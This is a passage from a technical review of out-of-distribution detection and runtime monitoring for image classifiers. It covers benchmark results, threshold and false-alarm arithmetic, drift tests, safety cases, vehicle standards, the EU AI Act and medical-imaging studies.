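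SPROD represents each class by prototypes, which are averages of its training features, and scores an image by its distance to the nearest prototype. A single average represents a class poorly if most of its images share a background. Suppose the first of two features describes the bird and the second describes the background. Waterbirds lie at (0.4, 1) on water and (0.4, 0) on land, and 90% of them are on water, so their average is (0.4, 0.9). Landbirds lie at (−0.4, 0) on land and (−0.4, 1) on water, and 90% of them are on land, so their average is (−0.4, 0.1). A waterbird on land is closest to the landbird average, at a distance of 0.81. An empty lake at (0, 1) is only 0.41 from the waterbird average, so it would be scored as more in-distribution than the waterbird on land.

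SPROD first classifies the training images with these averages. It then creates separate prototypes for the misclassified images in each class, reassigns every image to the nearest prototype of its class and recomputes the averages. In the example, the waterbirds on land get a prototype at (0.4, 0), and the other waterbird prototype moves to (0.4, 1). The waterbird on land is now at distance 0 and the empty lake at 0.4, which is the right order. The method needs no background labels, but it relies on misclassification to reveal the unusual groups.

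The table gives the AUROC with a pretrained ResNet-50. The unfamiliar images are empty scenes, bald men, city or country scenes without cars, animals left out of training, and objects that ImageNet classifiers mistake for a known class, such as bird feeders without birds.

| Detector | Birds | Hair colour | Cars | Animals | ImageNet cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.3% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.1% |
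| Energy | 62.0% | 45.4% | 38.4% | 79.9% | 80.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2% | 57.8% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 61.6% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% |

SPROD had the highest AUROC on every task, although it barely beat nearest neighbours on birds. On the hair-colour task, it still failed to flag 93.7% of the bald men as out-of-distribution at the usual threshold. Feature-based detectors did much better than softmax on the two-class bird and car tasks, but this advantage shrank or disappeared on the tasks with many classes.

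Zohrabi and colleagues also found that training the whole network further on the bird photographs generally made detection worse, especially for detectors that use features. This may help explain why the Mahalanobis detector did so badly in Ming and colleagues' experiment. Scores for nominally the same task can differ widely between papers. Regmi reported an AUROC of 82.5% for softmax on the bald men, compared with 46.0% here.

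### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects to the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar images with a classifier trained only on familiar ones, an objection that better test sets would not resolve. Such a classifier learns whatever separates its classes. One trained to tell cats from dogs need not represent what makes an aeroplane different from both, and an aeroplane may have a feature that the classifier associates with one of them.

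Output scores measure a classifier's uncertainty about which known class is correct, not whether the image belongs to any of them. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of output scores was only about 60%. Conversely, unfamiliar pictures of striped textures received about the same confidence as familiar images, and detection was close to chance.

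Feature scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, so they help only if the network has learned features that differ between the two. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images gives an estimate of how much information the features contain. A real detector does not have the unfamiliar images in advance, but even with them the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. In a second test, examples of the unfamiliar images were used to choose the number of feature directions for the Mahalanobis detector, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked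 best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs worse, so no single choice suited all three.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. The largest DINOv2 model still had an error of more than 5% in the linear test on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Li and colleagues go too far in calling the linear test's error irreducible, because a non-linear detector might separate images that a linear one cannot, and earlier layers may hold information that the last one lacks.

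They also criticise several common remedies:

- Averaging over many plausible models captures uncertainty that comes from limited data. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar images do not become any rarer.
- An extra "unfamiliar" class works if its training examples resemble what arrives later. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
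- Outlier Exposure improved detection of most new classes but cost a CIFAR-10 classifier more than 10 points of accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance.

Defenders can reply that a detector can recognise an aeroplane as unfamiliar without representing it, as long as the aeroplane activates few of the features that signal a cat or a dog. Dietterich and Guyer explain the success of the maximum logit this way. A network with 1,000 classes also has to learn many more distinctions than one with two. In the ImageNet-OOD tests, softmax had an AUROC of about 80%, far from perfect but well above chance. Li and colleagues prove that detection can fail, but how often it fails has to be measured.

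That defence covers only unfamiliar images like those in the test. The reason is clear from the quantity a detector would ideally compute. If a share $\pi$ of incoming images is unfamiliar, the odds that an image $x$ is one of them are

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

The training images provide information about $p_{\text{familiar}}$ only. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a single feature that averages 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A perfect model of the familiar data gives low scores to values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model wrongly centred far below 0 fits the familiar data very badly, but because it treats larger values as less familiar, its AUROC is 92.1%, the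 best possible here. If the unfamiliar images averaged −2 instead, the same model would be almost always wrong.

Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no detector can come with a guarantee without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. Informally, if a detector accepts some images, the unfamiliar data could consist entirely of images it accepts. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption, for instance that unfamiliar images lie some minimum distance from the training data in feature space. Developers then have to show that the assumption holds where they use the system.

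### Errors or unfamiliarity?

Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that a monitor should catch the model's errors, not unfamiliar inputs as such. By that standard, an alarm is useless when the classifier correctly reads a stop sign in fog, but useful when it misreads a sign on a clear day, even though the image is familiar. The two aims coincide when an object belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, because any label it assigns is wrong.

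It can still make sense to flag an unfamiliar image that the classifier gets right. Developers know the error rate only for images like those they tested, and a few correct answers aren't enough to estimate it for a new kind. If a classifier's true error rate on images from a new scanner were 10%, it would still get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time. Developers can also use flagged images to decide which data to collect. There is less reason to flag images from the new scanner once developers have tested enough of them to measure the error rate.

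Risk-coverage evaluation measures errors directly. Coverage is the share of images that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images with a wrong answer. Lowering the score threshold for acceptance increases coverage, and a good score keeps risk low as coverage increases. Suppose the system's answers for five images, ordered from highest to lowest score, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As the system accepts the images one by one, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The average, about 0.20, approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

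The AURC gives great weight to errors near the top of the ranking. If the first wrong answer moved from third place to first, the average would rise to 0.50. A newer version, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images instead of the number accepted. The same move raises it from 0.16 to 0.24. Lower is better for both measures, and both depend on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the detector.

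Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both measures to compare 22 scores. In the main tests, they trained each combination of network and training method five times. When they tested detection of unfamiliar images, they left out misclassified familiar ones, so how a score ranked them could not affect its result. They tested detection of misclassified images separately.

One benchmark study grouped the detection scores that a statistical test could not tell apart from the best. These groups had 2.5 members on average. With FPR95 they grew to 4.1, but still included the winner by AUGRC in 83% of 48 test settings, so FPR95 mostly produced more ties rather than different winners. The results also depended on how the test sets were divided. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied in the far category when the test sets were split into near and far, as in OpenOOD. With a separate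 middle category, one score led in the middle and two others led on the most distant images.

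## From a detector score to a monitor in a running system

Benchmarks mostly compare detectors across many thresholds, but a system in use has one threshold and must respond whenever an image scores below it. A runtime monitor checks a model during operation and can trigger a fallback, such as asking a person to take over.

### One image from camera to decision

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitored system that finds the runway in images from a landing approach. It handles each image in this order:

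1. An operating-conditions check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with specified limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees.
2. An image check measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any value is extreme by the standard of the training images.
3. The model, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, draws a box around the runway.
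4. An output check compares the model's raw outputs for that box with the ranges it recorded for correct detections in training.

If an image fails any check, the system rejects it or discards the prediction. The experiment ends there, but an operational system also needs a fallback. Hodge and colleagues mention calling a human operator or continuing safely with reduced performance.

Most post-hoc detectors belong at the fourth step, because they need the model's features or logits. Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitoring" for the second step. They argue that an unusual feature can come from either an unusual image or a model error on an ordinary one.

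They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. A prediction counted as wrong if the model missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or placed the bounding box too inaccurately. The table gives shares of all images.

| Checks in use | Wrong predictions rejected | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
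| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the checks roughly halved the number of accepted errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have removed errors on 8.2% of all images, not much less than the 9.7% the checks removed. Among the accepted images, 17.7% of predictions were still wrong, compared with 20.2% without a monitor. Only the output check clearly beat random rejection, catching almost twice as many errors. The operating-conditions check has a separate justification, since nobody has claimed that the model works outside those conditions. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system rejects too many usable images for safety-critical use.

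### Setting the threshold

A team can set a threshold using only familiar images. Suppose it has 999 familiar images that it did not use for training, and it places the threshold at the 50th lowest score. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and causing a false alarm.

The 5% is an average over possible samples of 999 images. For any one sample, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. A much lower target needs many more images. For a target of 0.1%, the team would have to set the threshold at the lowest of the 999 scores, so a single odd image could determine it.

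The calculation also assumes that new images come from the same source. Images of one patient or one road resemble each other, so a team that splits them between the training and calibration sets will underestimate false alarms on new patients or roads. Dario and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping all images of each runway in the same part of their data.

Their image check, which takes its limits from the training images, shows how much the share of flagged images can change on new images. If those limits cut off 1% at each end of each of the four measurements, the check would flag at most 8% of the training images. It flagged 19.1% of the test images. Some test images were outside the specified operating conditions, so the new runways may not explain the whole increase.

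An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group of scans. If 90% of scans come from one scanner with a 3% rate and 10% come from another with a 23% rate, the overall rate is 5%.

The miss rate depends on how unfamiliar images score, so it can't be estimated from familiar ones. Dario and colleagues corrupted their test images and applied the same image check with the same limits. It accepted 0.2% of the images with the mildest level of added noise, but 80.6% of those with a medium level of frosted blur. The 19.4% it rejected was almost the same share as for clean images, so the check hardly responded to the blur, even though the blur had raised the model's error rate from 20.2% to 38.6%.

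A team can measure a detector's miss rate for each kind of unfamiliar image it thinks to test, such as noisy or blurred images. To combine these into one miss rate for future operation, the team would also need to know how often each kind will occur, including kinds it has not thought of.

### How many alarms are right

Even when the miss rate is known, most alarms can be false if unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them while falsely flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 9 true alarms and, on average, 49.5 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of images is unfamiliar, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

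$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

With the same detector, 67% of alarms would be right if one scan in ten were unfamiliar, but only 1.8% if one in a thousand were. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases, since it does not depend on how common unfamiliar scans are. At the original rate of 10 unfamiliar scans in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%, with no increase in misses, for half of the alarms to be right.

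Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A rate of 58 or 59 alarms per 1,000 scans may be acceptable if a radiologist can see in a few seconds that a scan shows a knee, but the same rate would not be acceptable if each alarm made a car brake. Hodge and colleagues consider having few misses more important than a high AUROC in safety-critical use, but they warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

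### Combining frames from a camera

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour. One remedy is to respond only if the detector flags several frames in a row. The table shows the effect of three rules, assuming that frames are independent and that the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar ones.

| Rule | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching an object visible for three frames |
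|---|---|---|
| Any single frame | 1,800 | 99.9% |
| At least two of three frames | 261 | 97.2% |
| Three frames in a row | 4.5 | 72.9% |

The figure of 4.5 comes from multiplying 36,000 by 0.05 three times, which assumes that false alarms in successive frames are independent. But frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused a false alarm in one is likely to cause another in the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 5%, but a false alarm is followed by another 80% of the time. There would be 360 runs of false alarms an hour, and 64% of them would last at least three frames. The three-frame rule would then leave about 230 separate false warnings an hour, roughly 50 times the original figure.

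Longer runs would reduce that number further but slow the response. With the rule of three, the system responds at least 0.2 seconds after the first alarm, and a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres in that time. The rule also cannot respond to anything visible for only one or two frames. A short window does not help if a patch of fog causes false alarms for several minutes. A team therefore has to measure false warnings per hour on long recordings of ordinary driving, because it cannot derive them from the error rate for single images.

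Video also makes it possible to check a model's output for inconsistencies over time, such as an object that disappears from one frame to the next. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that do this.

### Drift monitoring

Some changes are invisible in single images but clear in a large group. If a hospital starts treating many more children, each scan may still look familiar because the training data included some children, even though their share of the scans has grown. Drift monitoring looks for such changes by comparing a window of recent inputs with a reference set, usually taken from the training data or an early period of normal use.

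A two-sample test measures whether the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would normally produce. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number per image, such as brightness or the detector score. For every value $s$, it calculates the share $F(s)$ of images at or below $s$ in each group, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_s \big| F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s) \big|$$

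Suppose half of the reference images have a detector score below 6, but 60% of new images do after a change to the scanner's software, a gap of 0.10 at that score. With 10,000 reference images and a window of 100 recent ones, $D$ has to exceed about 0.137 before the test reports drift at the usual 5% level, so the test would usually miss a change of this size. With a window of 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.045 and the test would almost certainly detect it. A clinic that takes 50 scans a day would need 20 days to fill that window with new images. Single-image detection has no such delay, and it can catch one knee X-ray among 1,000 chest X-rays, which would hardly affect $D$.

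An image has thousands of features, and a test on one of them can miss changes in the others. Testing 100 features separately at the 5% level would produce about five false reports if nothing had changed. Hodge and colleagues describe a commercial system from Striveworks that first compresses each input into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The system then uses the Mahalanobis distance for single inputs and tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for groups.

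Repeated testing causes false reports too. One test a day at the 5% level produces about 18 false reports a year without any drift. In video, 1,000 consecutive frames cover only 100 seconds of one street and will nearly always differ from a reference set covering a whole city. The window has to be long enough, or the frames far enough apart, to cover the normal range of places and lighting. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time spans, because warehouse lighting fails suddenly, while the plants around a farm robot change slowly.

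Inputs can drift without making the model less accurate. Suppose a model is right on 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. If the share of hard cases falls from 20% to 10%, its accuracy rises from 94.4% to 96.2%. The change may also be irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. Its inputs look very different, but the ceiling's colour does not matter for avoiding obstacles.

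Accuracy can also fall without drift in the inputs. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the same images need different labels, and a test that uses only the images cannot detect this. To find out whether accuracy has changed, a team needs correct labels for recent cases, and these labels often arrive late or require expert work.

### The monitor's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and work out what each component must do to prevent them. For example, they might claim that a car will not act on a misread traffic sign outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is meant to work in. To support this claim, they must also show that the car can recognise the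 limits of the ODD, that the monitor detects when the car crosses them, and that the fallback brings the car to a safe state in time.

The first of these claims needs a definition that sensors can check. The ODD in the runway study excludes fog and rain, but the data had no weather information, so the operating-conditions check covered only position and attitude. The ODD must also match the training data. Only 64% of the 12,212 original training images were inside the ODD, and the researchers removed the rest.

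For the second claim, Hodge and colleagues recommend a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Testers who did not develop the model should check whether it meets its requirements. The test evidence covers only the kinds of unfamiliar image tested, so the safety case has to include an argument that these kinds represent what the system will encounter.

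The third claim depends on speed. A monitor that usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds may be too slow when it matters. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

They also criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as meaning "safe". High accuracy does not prove safety either. At 10 frames a second, a component that is right on 99% of frames still fails on 360 frames an hour, and the safety case has to show how the rest of the system handles those errors.

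Work on a safety case continues after the system enters service. The team can use the monitor's logs to identify assumptions that no longer hold, for instance because fog is more common than the designers expected. If the team finds a lasting change through drift monitoring, it may have to collect new data, retrain the model and revise the ODD and the safety case.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

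The protection a monitor provides depends on whether it catches the images on which the model is wrong. The share of images with an undetected error is

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{error})$$

Suppose a model gets 20% of unfamiliar images wrong and the monitor misses 10% of unfamiliar images. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 2% of unfamiliar images lead to an undetected error. If every miss falls on an image that the model gets wrong, the figure is 10%. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so a safety case needs the miss rate on the unfamiliar images that the model gets wrong.

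A detector that uses the classifier's own features is likely to fail on the same inputs as the classifier. For instance, the leopard-print sofa's texture causes both the wrong answer and the high detector score.

In the runway study, the output check caught 20% of the model's errors on clean images. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the output check caught only 6% of those errors. The image check, which does not use the model, caught all of them by rejecting every image.

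Even a separate detector can share the model's camera, training data or mistaken assumptions. For example, if the training set contains mislabelled images of an object that the model should not accept, both may treat that object as familiar. A detector that uses a different sensor is more independent. In the runway study, the position data for the operating-conditions check did not come from the camera, so image noise could not affect the check, but the check could not detect the noise either.

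### What the vehicle standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address these risks in road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur even though no part is broken, because the intended function or its design is inadequate or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. A working camera system that misreads an unfamiliar object is a typical case.

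The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Developers must identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, improve the design and test the known hazardous scenarios. They must also provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, and monitor vehicles in use for new hazards. A monitor can contribute to several of these tasks, but the standard does not require an OOD detector.

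ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification for AI components in road vehicles. ISO can issue this type of document faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manage the quality and coverage of data, test the component, and keep checking its safety after release. They must combine the evidence in an assurance argument, much as they would in a safety case.

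### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform in use. Neither article mentions OOD detection, but a monitor with a fallback could help a provider comply with Article 15, and drift monitoring could help with Article 72.

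The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates and duties depend on the product.

| Product | Articles 15 and 72 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices that count as high-risk | Apply directly | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk uses listed separately in the Act, such as safety components for managing road traffic | Apply directly | 2 December 2027 |
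| Cars, aircraft and trains | Do not apply directly; the laws for each sector are to adopt the robustness requirements | No single date |
| Machinery | Do not apply directly since July 2026; machinery law is to adopt both | By 2 August 2028 |

An AI system generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and medical device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Device models on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission can limit the robustness duty where medical device law already provides equivalent protection. It cannot limit Article 72 in this way, and it must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

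Future civil aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's robustness requirements into account, but the new provisions do not mention Article 72. Monitoring aircraft systems in service therefore remains a matter for aviation law.

The European Union also changed its definition of a safety component, which now expressly covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A machine-learning monitor in a high-risk medical device appears to fit this definition. If it does, the detector itself would have to meet robustness requirements.

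## Monitoring medical image analysis

Unfamiliar images reach a clinic's classifier in several ways:

- Someone sends the wrong type of image, such as a chest X-ray to a program that reads photographs of the retina.
- The image is blurred or badly lit, or contains something the training images lacked, such as ink, a ruler or a pacemaker.
- The hospital buys a new scanner, changes the stain on its tissue slides or starts treating a different group of patients.
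- A clear image from the usual scanner shows a disease missing from the classifier's list.

The wrong type of image is usually the easiest problem to detect, and an unseen disease is among the hardest. A change in the mix of patients may not show in any single scan, so only drift monitoring can detect it.

### Rejecting the wrong type of image

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, examines how much computing the easiest case needs. The task is to separate fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye in colour, from other medical images such as brain scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and endoscopy images. Other types of retinal image, such as fluorescent-dye angiograms, also count as non-fundus.

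The simple detector takes 39 hand-designed measurements of each image, including brightness, colours and the roundness of the visible area, and passes them to 100 decision trees. The deep detector is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on this task. Both learned from labelled fundus and non-fundus images. The researchers used 45,909 images for training and internal tests and 15,234 for external tests.

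Both detectors had an AUROC of 100.0% at every image size. With the smallest images, the trees classified 99.9% of the external images correctly and the network 99.7%. The trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and the network took 183. Excluding the time to load the model and the image, the network needs about 10 milliseconds and the trees about 16, so the trees may have no speed advantage on a server that keeps the model in memory.

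The detectors achieved near-perfect scores on images that were mostly of kinds included in their training data. One collection of skin photographs and one of endoscopy images are listed for both training and external testing. The external set contains only 597 fundus photographs. An accuracy of 99.9% on this set means about 15 errors, and if all of them were on fundus photographs, the detector would reject 2.5% of the usable images.

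The trees relied most on a round outline, dark corners and smooth texture. A badly blurred fundus photograph has all three, so the trees would probably accept it. A clinic therefore needs a separate check for image quality.

### New scanners, stains and tissues

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built *OpenMIBOOD* to test detectors on harder cases. Its three benchmarks include 14 data sets and are based on brain scans, microscope images of tissue and video frames from keyhole surgery. They tested 24 post-hoc detectors and found that results from benchmarks of everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images.

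*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed results for the tissue benchmark. The classifier looks for dividing cells in patches of 50 by 50 pixels, all from one source. Seven near-OOD sets come from other scanners, staining methods or cancer types, and two far-OOD sets come from different medical applications.

Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 55.2% on the near-OOD sets and 81.1% on the far-OOD sets. ViM, which combines features and logits, reached 64.1% and 92.9%. Small patches from a new scanner evidently have features similar to those from the old scanner, at least in a classifier trained to find dividing cells. Whether a clinic should flag such a patch depends on how accurately the classifier classifies it, which these AUROCs do not measure.

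### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In a well-known psychology experiment, people watch a video and count the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many fail to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that artefacts tend to be easier for a detector to find when they resemble the part of the image that the classifier uses for its diagnosis. This goes against the usual assumption that unfamiliar images get harder to detect as they become more like the training data.

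Their main tests use ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts. The unfamiliar images show lesions with ink marks on the skin or with a colour chart beside them. The researchers sorted the artefacts by colour and measured how far each colour was from that of an average lesion, a reddish brown:

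$$d = \sqrt{(R-176)^2 + (G-116)^2 + (B-77)^2}$$

A chart counted as similar to a lesion if the distance between their colours was below 90, which included red charts (81) but not black ones (124). The study also includes chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts. It covers 40 detectors with 3,795 settings in total. For each test, the researchers trained 25 versions of the classifier.

According to the abstract, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in feature space, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. This is probably a relative increase, because the paper uses "pp" for percentage points elsewhere. The table shows the AUROC of six detectors on a ResNet-18 and groups black ink with the other colours that do not resemble a lesion.

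| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Red, orange or yellow charts | Green, blue, black or grey charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| ODIN | 72.8% | 72.4% | 59.7% | 57.0% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Gram matrices | 80.3% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |

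All six detectors did better with the lesion-like colours, but the size of the effect varied. For the Mahalanobis detector, the gap was 13 points for ink and 1 point for charts. Averaged over both kinds of artefact, detectors that use hidden features lost 7.1 points when the colour was unlike a lesion, while detectors that use the classifier's output or its last features lost 1.5. A smaller loss does not mean better detection overall, since the Mahalanobis detector was far ahead of softmax on charts of any colour.

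Missing the other colours matters because the classifier also made more mistakes on those images. Its accuracy was 20 points lower with purple ink than on clean images and 9 points lower with black ink.

### Is colour really the cause?

Red and black charts might come from different clinics with different cameras, so a detector could be responding to the camera rather than the chart's colour. To test this, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts and left the rest of each image unchanged. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the others the colour of an average lesion. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 96.1% for lesion-coloured charts and 93.8% for black ones, so a small difference remained.

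An experiment with chest X-rays gives the most direct evidence that the classifier's task matters. The researchers trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, and added small squares of varying brightness to test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened only the heart in every image, trained new networks, and tested with the same squares. This time the AUROC was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

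The ink results are less certain than they look. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists in its supplement only 22 images with red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. The paper's narrow confidence intervals come from retraining the network 25 times, so they do not reflect how the result would vary with different red-ink images. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 77% measured on 22 unfamiliar images has a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points.

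The researchers also chose the best settings separately for each type of artefact, including which layer of the network to use. A clinic has to choose one layer before it knows which artefacts will appear. With some layers, red ink was no longer easier to detect than purple or black.

One table in the supplement lists blue ink as similar to the metal nuts and black ink as dissimilar, but the results have these labels reversed. The colour listed as "black" is bluer than the one listed as "blue", so the table's rows are probably swapped. Even with the labels corrected, this is a weak test because the two inks are almost equally far from the colour of the nuts.

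### Why the detector discounts colour, and a remedy

Anthony and colleagues suspect that black ink changes the features but that the detector gives the change too little weight. A Mahalanobis detector gives little weight to directions in which familiar images vary widely, so a large shift caused by black ink could count for less than a small one caused by red ink.

To check this, the researchers found the main directions in which the training features vary. For each direction $k$, they measured how well it separates lesion-like artefacts from the others:

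$$I_k = \max(\text{AUROC}_k,\; 1-\text{AUROC}_k)$$

A value of 0.5 means the direction carries no information about the artefact's colour, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. Directions along which the training images varied more tended to have higher values, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

The remedy deletes the five directions with the highest $I_k$. If the columns of $U$ are these directions and $F$ is an image's feature vector, the detector uses

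$$F_\perp = (I - UU^\top)F$$

where $I$ without an index is the identity matrix. The researchers found the directions with colour charts and then tested the detector on ink. For ink unlike a lesion, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8%, while for red ink it hardly changed, at 77.5%. The calculation adds about 2 milliseconds per image.

The explanation does not fully account for this success. If the only problem were that colour shifts get too little weight, deleting those directions would worsen it by giving those shifts no weight at all. Each direction can only add to the distance, so deleting some should help mainly when they contribute more noise than signal.

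The remedy is also sensitive to the number of deleted directions. With ten instead of five, the AUROC for ink unlike a lesion dropped to 59.4%, and with 20 it was below chance. A team would need examples of artefacts to choose both the directions and their number, and a new kind of artefact might require different choices. For XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, deleting five directions made detection worse for every group of ink and charts.

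The researchers also tried random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation during training. They judge this unreliable because it narrowed the gap in detection between ink colours for some detectors and widened it for others. But good detection of both groups is more useful to a clinic than a narrow gap. With mild changes, the Mahalanobis detector improved to 85.6% for red ink and 70.9% for the other colours, and the classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Softmax's detection of red ink fell from 69.8% to 63.5%.

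### Is shape the right cue in medicine?

The round outline of a fundus photograph is enough to distinguish it from a chest X-ray, and an enlarged heart differs from a normal one in size and shape. But a patch from the middle of a microscope slide of tissue often has no object with an outline, and the pattern of cells across the patch identifies the tissue.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies six fields in which texture matters at least as much as shape. Only one, the classification of colon tissue, is medical. The others are textiles, ground surfaces, computer-generated images, galaxies and satellite photographs.

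One study split each image into components of different frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The study removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained networks from scratch. On about 77,000 images of colon tissue in 14 classes, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 84% to 88%. Hibou-L, a model more than ten times as large and pretrained on tissue images, reached 90%.

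The ordinary network evidently relied too much on gradual changes and too little on fine detail. The lowest-frequency component alone accounted for 24% of its accuracy. Shrinking the images from 224 to 56 pixels across raised that share to 35%, so shrinking medical images to save computing time may strengthen this reliance.

Training that suppresses texture is poorly suited to tissue classifiers, because fine detail and stain colour can be part of the diagnosis. The Texture-Penalized Prototype Network from the German Aerospace Center, for example, learns to suppress the effects of blur, noise and colour changes. A tissue classifier trained this way might lose information it needs to recognise the disease, and a detector that uses its features would lose it too.

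Şirin and colleagues measured classification accuracy, not out-of-distribution detection, so the consequences for a monitor are uncertain. In their texture-based tasks, mild blur hardly affected the ordinary networks, because they made little use of fine detail. A detector built on those networks' features might therefore accept an out-of-focus slide that a pathologist would reject.

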